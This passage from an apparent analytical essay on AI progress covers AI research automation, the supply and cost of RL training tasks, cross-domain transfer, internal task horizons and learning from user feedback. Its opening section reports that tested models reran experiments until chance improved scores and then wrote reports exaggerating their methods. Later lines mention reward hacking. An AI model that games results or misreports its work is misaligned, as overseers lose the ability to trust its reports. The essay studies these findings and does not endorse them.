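Much faster algorithmic progress would probably require AI to do a large part of the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently developed and in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but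 no internet access.

By a generous estimate, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by adapting methods it had already learned. Its method also slowed training, and at equal training time that share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, then wrote reports that made their methods look more useful and original than they were.

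Newer models did better, probably because they knew about SDPO from their training data, but they still didn't match its performance. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble implementing good ideas as well as thinking of them. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a research task, the agents also produced no fundamentally new method, although the stronger models chose and ran experiments much better than the weaker ones.

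But developers don't always need new ideas. ScaleRL beat earlier recipes by combining already published methods, and AI seems better suited to that sort of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol ran another model's post-training from a fairly vague prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes some projects in which AI systems propose and test ideas while people set priorities and judge the results. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI helps with research.

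AI agents that do research still need compute for experiments. In Owen and Bye's test, each agent's entire compute budget was smaller than the 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours that Khatri's team used for a single early comparison run. By a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt's formula, introduced earlier, doubling research labour speeds up software progress by 46% if compute for experiments stays fixed. Doubling labour would therefore raise a threefold yearly efficiency gain to fivefold, and effective RL compute would grow 20-fold a year instead of 12-fold. Restoring the early pace would take a 250-fold yearly efficiency gain, which would require about 19 times as much labour, even if RL never came close to a ceiling.

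## Will there be enough tasks to train on?

RL compute is useful only if developers have suitable tasks to train models on. Pretraining uses text that people have already written, but Kourabi and Patel point out that RL has no ready-made supply of tasks, so developers have to build most of them from scratch.

### How much compute can one task absorb?

A group of attempts that all succeed teaches a model as little as one in which all fail, so Xiaomi dropped both kinds when training *MiMo-V2.6*. If a model passes a task with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include at least one pass and one failure is

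1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model has a 2% chance of passing a task on each attempt, 16 attempts have a 28% chance of including both a success and a failure. That chance is almost 100% when the pass rate is 50%, and 15% when it is 99%. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build RL environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As the model improves, some tasks therefore become too easy to train on, while some harder ones become usable.

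Developers can also reuse tasks, up to a point. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on maths problems, keeping the total amount of training fixed while varying the number of different problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 times the models overfitted and did worse on new problems. Developers can also have models make more attempts each time a task comes up, but *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off.

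Together, these quantities give a rough limit on useful compute:

useful RL compute = useful tasks × repeats × attempts per repeat × tokens per attempt × FLOP per token

A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token and train on it. If training uses each task 25 times, with 64 attempts each time, it requires the following numbers of tasks.

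| Tokens per attempt | Tasks for 10²⁴ FLOP of RL | Tasks for 10²⁵ FLOP | Tasks for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 78,000 | 780,000 | 7.8 million |
| 100,000 | 7,800 | 78,000 | 780,000 |
| 1 million | 780 | 7,800 | 78,000 |

### Why 2025 looked tight

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warned that it might be hard to find, write or generate enough diverse problems. Some sceptics on online forums noted that other developers had roughly matched o3-mini on benchmarks by post-training on only 15,000 to 120,000 problems. They argued that if few other problems would have helped, RL had scaled only a little by using up a scarce supply of useful problems, and might be a one-time improvement.

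This was a reasonable worry. With 10,000 tokens per attempt and the table's assumptions, sets of that size are enough for between 2 × 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, is already within that range. But the small sets showed only how few problems it took to catch up with o3-mini, not how much a larger set would add.

Even a large stock of raw material yields few tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) and kept only those with a clear description and tests that could score a solution. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original pull requests. To train its V3.2 model, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, where programmers share code.

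### Buying tasks

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare ones costing $20,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The hypothetical model needs 780,000 for 10²⁶ FLOP of RL at 100,000 tokens per attempt, so the budget could supply much or all of what it needs, provided most of the tasks were good.

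By January 2026, more than 35 companies were selling environments. Copies of websites, in which agents practise tasks such as ordering food, often cost about $20,000 each, and one copy can support hundreds of tasks. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these copies. A high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat app, can cost around $300,000.

Firms that hire experts to write and grade tasks have also grown quickly. One of them, Mercor, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which draws on a report in The Information. Developers of foundation models accounted for 91% of that revenue, and June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. These are Mercor's own figures from a time when it was reportedly raising money, and they include work such as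 evaluating models. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes Scale AI's estimate that RL made up over half of its training work, up from under a quarter six months before.

Chinese developers are buying as well. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but gives no separate figure for RL environments.

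Spending on tasks is still small compared with spending on compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, OpenAI alone planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. Mercor's annualised revenue from all its customers is about 6% of that. Leading developers could afford to spend several times as much on tasks if they could find enough good ones.

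Quality is harder to buy. Environment makers told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check as a project grows. Contractors may have a language model do the work, and many website copies built for training are too buggy to be useful. Tasks must also resist reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended work. Sellers have an interest in saying that quality is scarce, but buyers seem to agree. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on data purchases and to blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. It also reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and that a check of 138 of the test's tasks found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Hastily written training tasks probably have many faults too, since even a widely used test did.

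### Making tasks from existing work

Developers can also turn their own work into tasks. Xiaomi collected programming requests from its employees, such as adding a feature or fixing a bug, and had AI agents write tests for the requested behaviour. Other agents searched existing programs for functions that a model could be asked to rebuild. For security tasks, Xiaomi used a public collection of tens of thousands of confirmed software bugs. The model has to write an input that triggers a particular bug, and a simple program checks that the crash has the right type and location.

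Xiaomi used AI for much of the checking too. A coding agent attempted each coding task four times, and an auditing agent looked for correct solutions that had failed the tests and wrong ones that had passed. Another agent searched the environments for ways to cheat, and Xiaomi kept fixing the environments until the agent found none. Checks like these use compute in place of scarce human time.

AI can also generate tasks in bulk. One method plants bugs in working software and keeps those that make at least one test fail. *SCALECUA* (2026) uses separate agents to propose, judge and check tasks in which a model operates a computer. It also joins tasks that the model can already do into longer ones, so that they are useful for training again. The system produced more than 24,000 tasks that a program could score, but only about 3,000 were good enough for RL.

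So far, training on more generated tasks has kept improving results. *CUA-Gym* (2026) cites two software engineering projects whose gains were still log-linear at tens of thousands of tasks, with no sign of levelling off. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar result with more than 45,000 coding environments, but adds that larger numbers help only if the environments are diverse. These numbers are far below the 780,000 in the table. Success on coding tests also doesn't show whether generators will work as well in fields where correct answers are harder to check.

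### Is a $2,000 task worth the money?

Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, argued that developers would soon pay much more for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the cost of the compute spent on each one. They expected attempts to average 500,000 tokens within a year, valued tokens at Grok 4's price of $15 per million, and assumed 64 attempts per task:

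500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If developers use the task in five runs, including research runs, they spend a total of $2,400 on compute for it. A developer that pays only $100 for a task is likely to waste that compute on poor training. So as compute per task rises, it makes sense to spend more on making each task. Mechanize predicted prices of a few thousand dollars per task.

Mechanize is right that task prices should rise in step with compute, but its argument doesn't determine how high they should be. Suppose a developer gains b points from each tenfold increase in compute per task and q points from each tenfold increase in spending on the quality of each task. The developer then does best by spending q/b dollars on quality for every dollar of compute. If q is a tenth of b, a developer who spends $2,400 on compute for a task should spend only $240 on the task itself.

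The $480 may also be too high for a typical task. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), estimated that compute for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000. He thought Mechanize had overstated future spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more, partly because many tasks are small and companies pay less for compute than they charge customers. He also expected spending on environments to lag behind spending on chips because it is harder to scale up quickly.

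Xiaomi's run shows how much the figure can vary. Each time it trained on a task, the model made 16 attempts of roughly 130,000 tokens each. For the larger model, that takes 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $3 of compute if an H100 costs $2 per hour and runs at an eighth of its peak speed. Even 25 repeats would cost under $80. At that scale it makes sense to generate tasks cheaply, and Mechanize's argument applies mainly to the largest models working on the longest tasks, which is also the market Mechanize wants to sell to.

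### Longer tasks need more compute but give fewer scores

Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that the length of models' responses was growing fivefold a year. If this continues while RL compute grows fourfold a year, a developer needs about a fifth fewer tasks each year, provided attempts and repeats per task stay the same. During the early phase, when RL compute was growing a thousandfold a year, a developer would have needed 200 times as many tasks each year by the same calculation. Task supply is therefore a much smaller obstacle once RL compute has caught up with pretraining.

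However, longer tasks only make it easier to use up compute. With 10²⁶ FLOP, the hypothetical model can make 1.25 billion attempts of 100,000 tokens each, or 125 million attempts of a million tokens each. If each attempt gets one score, the longer tasks provide a tenth as many scores.

Developers can make up for some of this by getting more information from each attempt. They can score each step of a task, or compare successful solutions to see which are better, as Xiaomi does. Such scores are less reliable when no program can check them, and they take more compute. The scores may still be worth using if long tasks teach skills that short ones don't, such as recovering from a mistake made hours earlier.

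Long tasks also cost more to make. Labs pay lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, having a lawyer work through a 40-hour task once costs $16,000. Tasks that need physical experiments cost even more, because each attempt needs its own experiment. Kourabi and Patel put a single biology experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts cost $32,000 before compute.

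### Has a shortage slowed RL yet?

GPT-5 is the closest thing to a known case of a task shortage. Epoch AI thought OpenAI didn't scale the model's RL further in 2025 partly because it lacked the training data, but this looks more like a delay than a limit. In Xiaomi's 2026 run, the larger model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6 as RL spending grew. The tasks bought and generated in 2026 also make it hard to defend the most pessimistic view, that RL would run out of useful problems almost immediately.

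A milder shortage would be hard to detect from outside. Developers that ran short of good tasks would probably train on worse ones or repeat old ones more often, so RL compute would keep growing while each tenfold increase improved models less. *AutoGym* (2026) argues that training environments, more than algorithms, increasingly limit progress, though this claim also helps promote the paper's own task generator. The complaints about quality fit that view, but they don't show how much faster models would have improved with better tasks.

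Better tasks won't necessarily speed up progress either. Greenblatt argues that they account for a substantial part of past gains, so developers may need to keep improving them just to stay on trend. Forecasts that extend past returns to RL compute therefore assume that the supply of good tasks will keep growing too. That assumption matters most for forecasts of fast progress across many kinds of work, especially if skills transfer poorly between fields and each field needs its own tasks.

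## Do gains in maths and code carry over to other work?

RL first became common in maths and code, but most paid work is in other fields. If training on maths problems also makes a model better at drafting contracts or planning experiments, the same RL compute improves all three. If it doesn't, each field needs its own tasks and its own share of the compute, and fields where nobody can score the model's attempts may gain nothing.

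### One budget, ten domains

Suppose a developer has 10²⁶ FLOP for RL and cares about ten domains, two of which are maths and code. In each domain, RL starts to help after 10²⁴ FLOP of relevant training, and every tenfold increase beyond that adds 2 points. With full transfer, all 10²⁶ FLOP count in every domain, so each gains 4 points whatever the developer trains on. With no transfer, the gains depend on how the developer divides the compute among the domains. The last column shows what happens in the following year if RL compute grows fourfold.

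| | Maths and code | Other eight domains | Average of all ten | Average gain in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points | 1.2 points |
| No transfer, equal split | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points | 1.2 points |
| No transfer, only maths and code trained | 3.4 points | 0 points | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |

If gains don't transfer and the developer splits its compute equally among ten domains, each domain gets a tenth of the compute, which delays its progress by 20 months. Progress after that is no slower, because the compute for each domain still quadruples every year. The delay grows with the number of domains that don't help each other, and would be five years with 1,000 of them.

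The last row is much worse, and a developer could end up there if it couldn't score attempts in the other eight domains. Transfer therefore matters most for work that developers can't train on directly with RL. Even weak transfer would help a lot, because returns are log-linear. If a tenth of the compute spent on maths counted elsewhere, spending the whole budget on maths would still give the other nine domains 2 points each.

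### What maths training does to small models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most that did well at maths had not carried their gains over to other tasks. Models trained with RL carried over more of their gains than models trained to imitate written-out solutions.

To check that the training method was responsible, the researchers trained two copies of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the same maths problems, one by imitation and one by RL. For imitation, they used solutions written by a larger model and kept only those with correct answers. For RL, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

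| Tests | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 28% | 50% | 54% |
| Other reasoning | 30% | 45% | 51% |
| Non-reasoning, such as following instructions | 46% | 21% | 53% |

RL on maths seems to carry over to other reasoning, but probably less than the average gain suggests. Scores rose by an average of 21 points across four non-maths tests, compared with 26 points in maths. Two thirds of that gain came from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 11% to 65%. Imitation training instead of RL raised it to 69%, so the base model may just have been failing to answer in the expected form. On the other three tests, which cover science, coding and medicine, RL added about 10 points on average.

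The planning test also accounts for most of the transfer that the researchers measured. They divided the average percentage improvement on other tests by the average percentage improvement in maths. The result for other reasoning tests was about 80%, but it would be about 15% without the planning test. RL on maths did help elsewhere, but probably much less than readers would conclude from the 80% figure.

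In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied which domains benefit from training in others. They took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. They trained Qwen base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on each set separately and on all six together, then tested every model across the domains.

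Performance in maths, code and science improved even when the model was trained on other domains. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model was trained on them directly. The pattern was much the same for both sizes of model. The base models had been pretrained on a great deal of maths, code and science, so the researchers suspect that RL in other domains brought out skills the models already had.

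Transfer also depended on the difficulty of the test. Training in other fields helped with the easier maths and code tests, but much less with AIME problems or a harder coding test, and hardly at all with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This suggests that maths training may not produce expert-level work in other fields.

Gains from training on maths can be narrow. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained mainly on maths, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 but only 0.5% on a set of logic grid puzzles. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the same base model on all six domains, and their model scored 34.9% on AIME and 45.2% on the puzzles. The training recipes also differed, so the data may not account for the whole gap.

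Training on all six sets together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone. The domains therefore didn't interfere with each other, which makes the equal split in the example more realistic. But the combined model was trained on six times as many problems, so the result doesn't show that shared training saves compute.

A forecast depends on how much the next tenfold increase in maths RL helps with other work, but both experiments mostly measure the effect of the first RL on a base model. At that stage the model has many things to learn that it only needs to learn once, such as how to present an answer or use a long chain of thought.

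Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the smaller model either on maths problems of mixed difficulty or mainly on hard ones. The hard problems raised its AIME score from 16% to 22% but lowered its score on HumanEval, an easy coding test, from 82% to 73%. On two tests with tables, its score fell by 3 points on one and rose by 3.5 on the other. These runs lasted only 200 steps, but they suggest that later gains in maths may transfer less than early ones.

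However, transfer to hard, unfamiliar tasks is possible. In the 2026 experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues described earlier, maths training improved results on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved. None of the experiments in this section used anything like a leading developer's compute, and larger models may transfer more.

### Leading models improve broadly but unevenly

METR found similar exponential trends in several domains besides software, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Domains would improve at the same pace, with some years behind others, if training were split equally among them without transfer, but partial transfer would also produce this kind of pattern. Leading developers now buy or generate tasks in many fields, so outsiders can't tell whether a model got better at legal work because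 it practised maths or because it practised legal work.

Visual perception is one area that lags behind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

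Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols. That makes sense if the model has misread the picture, because it then reasons from the wrong facts. RL that mainly teaches a model to use longer chains of thought would have the same limitation.

Kelly and colleagues started only with questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers also had to find a failure surprising, so the 73% shouldn't be taken as vision's share of all AI mistakes. *HumanSightBench* (2026) supports the general finding, as models again showed consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 visual questions. It established how easy the questions were for people separately from how models performed.

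These failures are still fairly good news for RL scaling. The number of mugs without steam is easy to check, so developers can build RL tasks to train this kind of skill, though they may have to pay for those tasks separately.

### Work without a checkable answer

Choosing a research direction is harder to train, because there is no answer key and results may take months. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research miss this gap because they use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their own first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced when attempting open-ended AI research.

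The rejected papers are good evidence that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing would take repeated tests of both kinds of work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with better models. On METR's open-ended task of designing AI evaluations, described earlier, models improved within a year but still produced nothing useful. Models can therefore improve at open-ended work while remaining much worse at it than at maths and code.

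### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Data from inside AI companies can help test whether benchmark gains carry over to real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google with the METR time horizons predicted from the same models' ECI scores, both at an 80% success rate. The predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

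The gap was even larger for the frontier as of 1 September 2026. The predicted horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's data come from its November report *Research acceleration* (2026), on how coding agents affect its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. METR's curve for the chance of success can convert these estimates into time horizons, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two ranges of task length.

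| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% time horizon from the fitted curve | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The fitted 80% horizon for October is 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, so the low internal figure looks right. This check is rough because even the shortest tasks in the table are much longer than 16 minutes.

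The pace of improvement depends heavily on the success rate used to measure the horizon. At 50%, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That isn't much slower than the four-month doubling that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. At 80%, the horizon barely grew. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied. Agents are learning to finish longer tasks some of the time, but they still fail too many short ones for the 80% horizon to grow much.

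This also helps explain a much more impressive claim. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the fitted curve, an agent has about a one-in-six chance of completing a 24-hour task alone. An agent can therefore sometimes do several days' work and still have an 80% horizon of a few minutes.

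AI also still often needs human help with longer tasks. Fortune (2026) reported from the September findings that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report, concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not significantly sped up the whole process.

### Does the gap mean that the benchmarks are wrong?

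One of the three objections Naam lists is that the ECI might not be the best basis for the comparison. This has some merit, because METR considered its test reliable only up to 16 hours, and 26.7 hours is well beyond that. Part of the gap could come from converting ECI scores into time horizons that nobody has measured directly.

A large lead for Anthropic over OpenAI and Google couldn't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because those gaps compare OpenAI's and Google's models with predictions from the same models' scores. Anthropic may have such a lead, and Naam's analysis could miss it, since the company hasn't published comparable figures and Naam used little or no Anthropic data.

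The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, matters more. An agent may lack permission to use a system, or a researcher may have left out information it needs. If a quarter of tasks are impossible without a person, success can never exceed 75%, so no model could reach an 80% horizon of any length. Leaving that quarter out of the October figures would raise the fitted 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about an hour. That factor of three or four would explain a good part of the gap, but not most of it.

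METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR's times are for someone with little knowledge of the project, such as a new contractor. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might work much faster, so a task that METR counts as two hours could count as half an hour inside the company. They also define success differently, since METR scores the finished result while OpenAI's figures count only work completed without human intervention. A researcher might step in even when the agent would have succeeded alone.

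Even so, METR's view that time horizons are uneven would lead us to expect a large gap. METR's software measurements may still be right, but the comparison shows that forecasters can't use them to estimate how much real research an AI system can do alone, at least when the work has to be reliable.

OpenAI's figures also differ by type of work. EconoTimes reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. Such code is easier to test than most work, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the only reason benchmark gains fail to carry over. Real software projects can also involve unfamiliar systems and goals that nobody has written down.

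### What AI judges could change

Developers can use RL on more kinds of work by having another model score the attempts. They can write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and ask an AI judge to mark each attempt against it. Cheng, Hao and colleagues used a simpler version for science questions, in which a small model decided whether an answer meant the same as a reference answer. For work with no reference answer, the judge has to assess quality itself.

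In the ten-domain example, a perfect judge would let the developer train on the other eight domains and move from the last row of the table to the equal split. Average progress in the next year would rise from 0.2 points to 1.2, even without transfer. Developers would still need suitable tasks in every domain and would have to pay for the judging.

Real judges make mistakes, and random mistakes increase the compute needed. Suppose a judge compares two attempts and picks the better one 75% of the time. In 100 comparisons, it pushes the model in the right direction 75 times and in the wrong direction 25 times, a net of 50. The developer therefore needs at least twice as many comparisons as with a perfect judge. If RL compute quadruples each year, that increase equals about six months of growth. At 55% accuracy, the developer needs at least ten times as many comparisons, which equals about 20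 months of growth.

More compute doesn't help if an AI judge's errors are all in the same direction. If the judge gives higher scores to long, confident reports, the model will learn to write them whether or not the research behind them is good. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI judges are equally weak in other fields that depend on judgement, it will be hard to use RL to improve the work for which developers most need those judges. Developers could use human experts instead, but then the number of attempts they can score depends on how many experts they can hire, and extra chips do little to raise that number.

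## Can models keep improving by learning from use?

Human experts can score only so many attempts, but users judge AI models' work all day. They keep some edits and undo others, run the code, and complain when an answer is wrong. Developers could use these reactions to continue training a model after its release. Users would then supply both the tasks and the scores, and developers already pay for the compute that produces the attempts.

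### Why train a model after release?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Developers have used up most of the best human-written data, or soon will, and that data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. Their example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, and its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more.

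Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years from rewards based on what actually happens. For example, a tutoring agent could learn from exam results. They think expert ratings limit progress because experts who judge plans in advance won't reward strategies they underrate. AlphaProof is only weak evidence that learning from outcomes would work elsewhere, since a proof checker gives a reliable score for every attempt and most jobs have nothing like it. *Position* (2026) argues more simply that deployed RL systems should never stop learning, because conditions keep changing after release.

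The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that models can't do ordinary jobs because they don't learn from use. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for the podcast and rated them 5 out of 10 at tasks such as picking clips. A human editor also makes mistakes at first, but learns from them. Researchers at Anthropic had told Patel that even if AI progress stalled, existing methods could automate white-collar work within five years, because companies could collect data on each task. Patel thought that if progress stalled, under a quarter of white-collar jobs would be automated. Patel also gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

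Patel has since come to expect superintelligence by 2030, but still thinks this weakness limits current models. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives GPT-6 as an example: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor."

### Notes or weights?

A model can carry lessons from one task to the next as notes or in a long context, which leaves its parameters (also called weights) unchanged. The developer can also train the lessons into the weights. Silver and Sutton count both methods as learning.

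Notes let a model learn from a single example, but they lose detail. Patel compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes undid an improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

Keeping the whole session avoids that problem but takes a lot of memory. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* estimates that Llama 3 70B, an open model, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. A million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes. Pretraining stores about 0.075 bits per token of training text in the model's weights, some 35 million times less. But a model needs many more examples to learn something through its weights, and one user rarely provides enough.

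The forecasts by Epoch AI and Ord count the compute for RL that changes a model's weights before release. Better notes would count in those forecasts as better use of inference compute. Only training on live use would add to RL itself, so only it could help RL scaling keep progress fast for longer. Patel's 2032 forecast is about what AI can do on the job, and either method could fulfill it.

### How Cursor trains on live use

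Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company turns those choices into training. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

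0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model learns to make a suggestion only when there is more than a 25% chance that the user will accept it. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can train again, because its training method needs suggestions from the current model.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that begins by collecting billions of tokens from live use. The system converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good.

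| | Tab | Composer 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 1.5–2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Volume | Over 400 million requests a day | Billions of tokens per cycle |
| Change in user behaviour | 28% higher acceptance rate, with 21% fewer suggestions | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups |
| Change in speed | Not given | 10.3% lower latency |

Tab's 28% gain is less impressive than it looks. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The new model mostly avoided showing suggestions people didn't want. That makes the product better, but it doesn't show that the model can write code it couldn't before.

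Composer's gains are small. If users had kept 70% of its edits before, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring that to 71.6%. Cursor doesn't say how many cycles the increase took, so we can't calculate a yearly rate. Live use also isn't the company's main training method. Jackson and colleagues say that models like Composer learn mainly in simulated coding environments, and Cursor attributes Composer 2.5's improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods.

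Microsoft used an AI judge to score attempts during RL for GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, and then compared versions of the model on real users, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). One new version, together with changes to the editor, reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10%, though this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In another test, Microsoft kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, which cut dismissals by 22%. User reactions therefore depend heavily on the product around the model, which makes them a noisy reward for training the model.

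Fine-tuning a model for a particular setting has produced gains similar in size to Composer's. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) found that developers accepted about 4.5% more of the code from a fine-tuned Gemini model than from the standard one.

### Learning from complaints

Chat has no equivalent of Tab's accept key, but a user's next message often shows what was wrong with an answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model itself to interpret that message. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets an explanation as well, and complains. The method adds the complaint to the original prompt and recalculates how likely the model would be to write each token of its old answer:

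signal for a token = log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 50% to 5%, the signal is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely next time. This resembles Cursor's use of hints to train Composer 2.5, except that the hint comes from a user.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The gains are modest, but the training required no ratings or answer keys.

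Other results are less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of users' complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. It also found that praise can be a bad signal, because some users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

Even a valid complaint may apply only to one person. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a fact and also asks for a kitchen analogy. The correction should change the model's answers for everyone, but most people don't want kitchen analogies. The paper's method trains one small set of extra parameters on general corrections and another to decide when an optional refinement applies.

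### What can go wrong?

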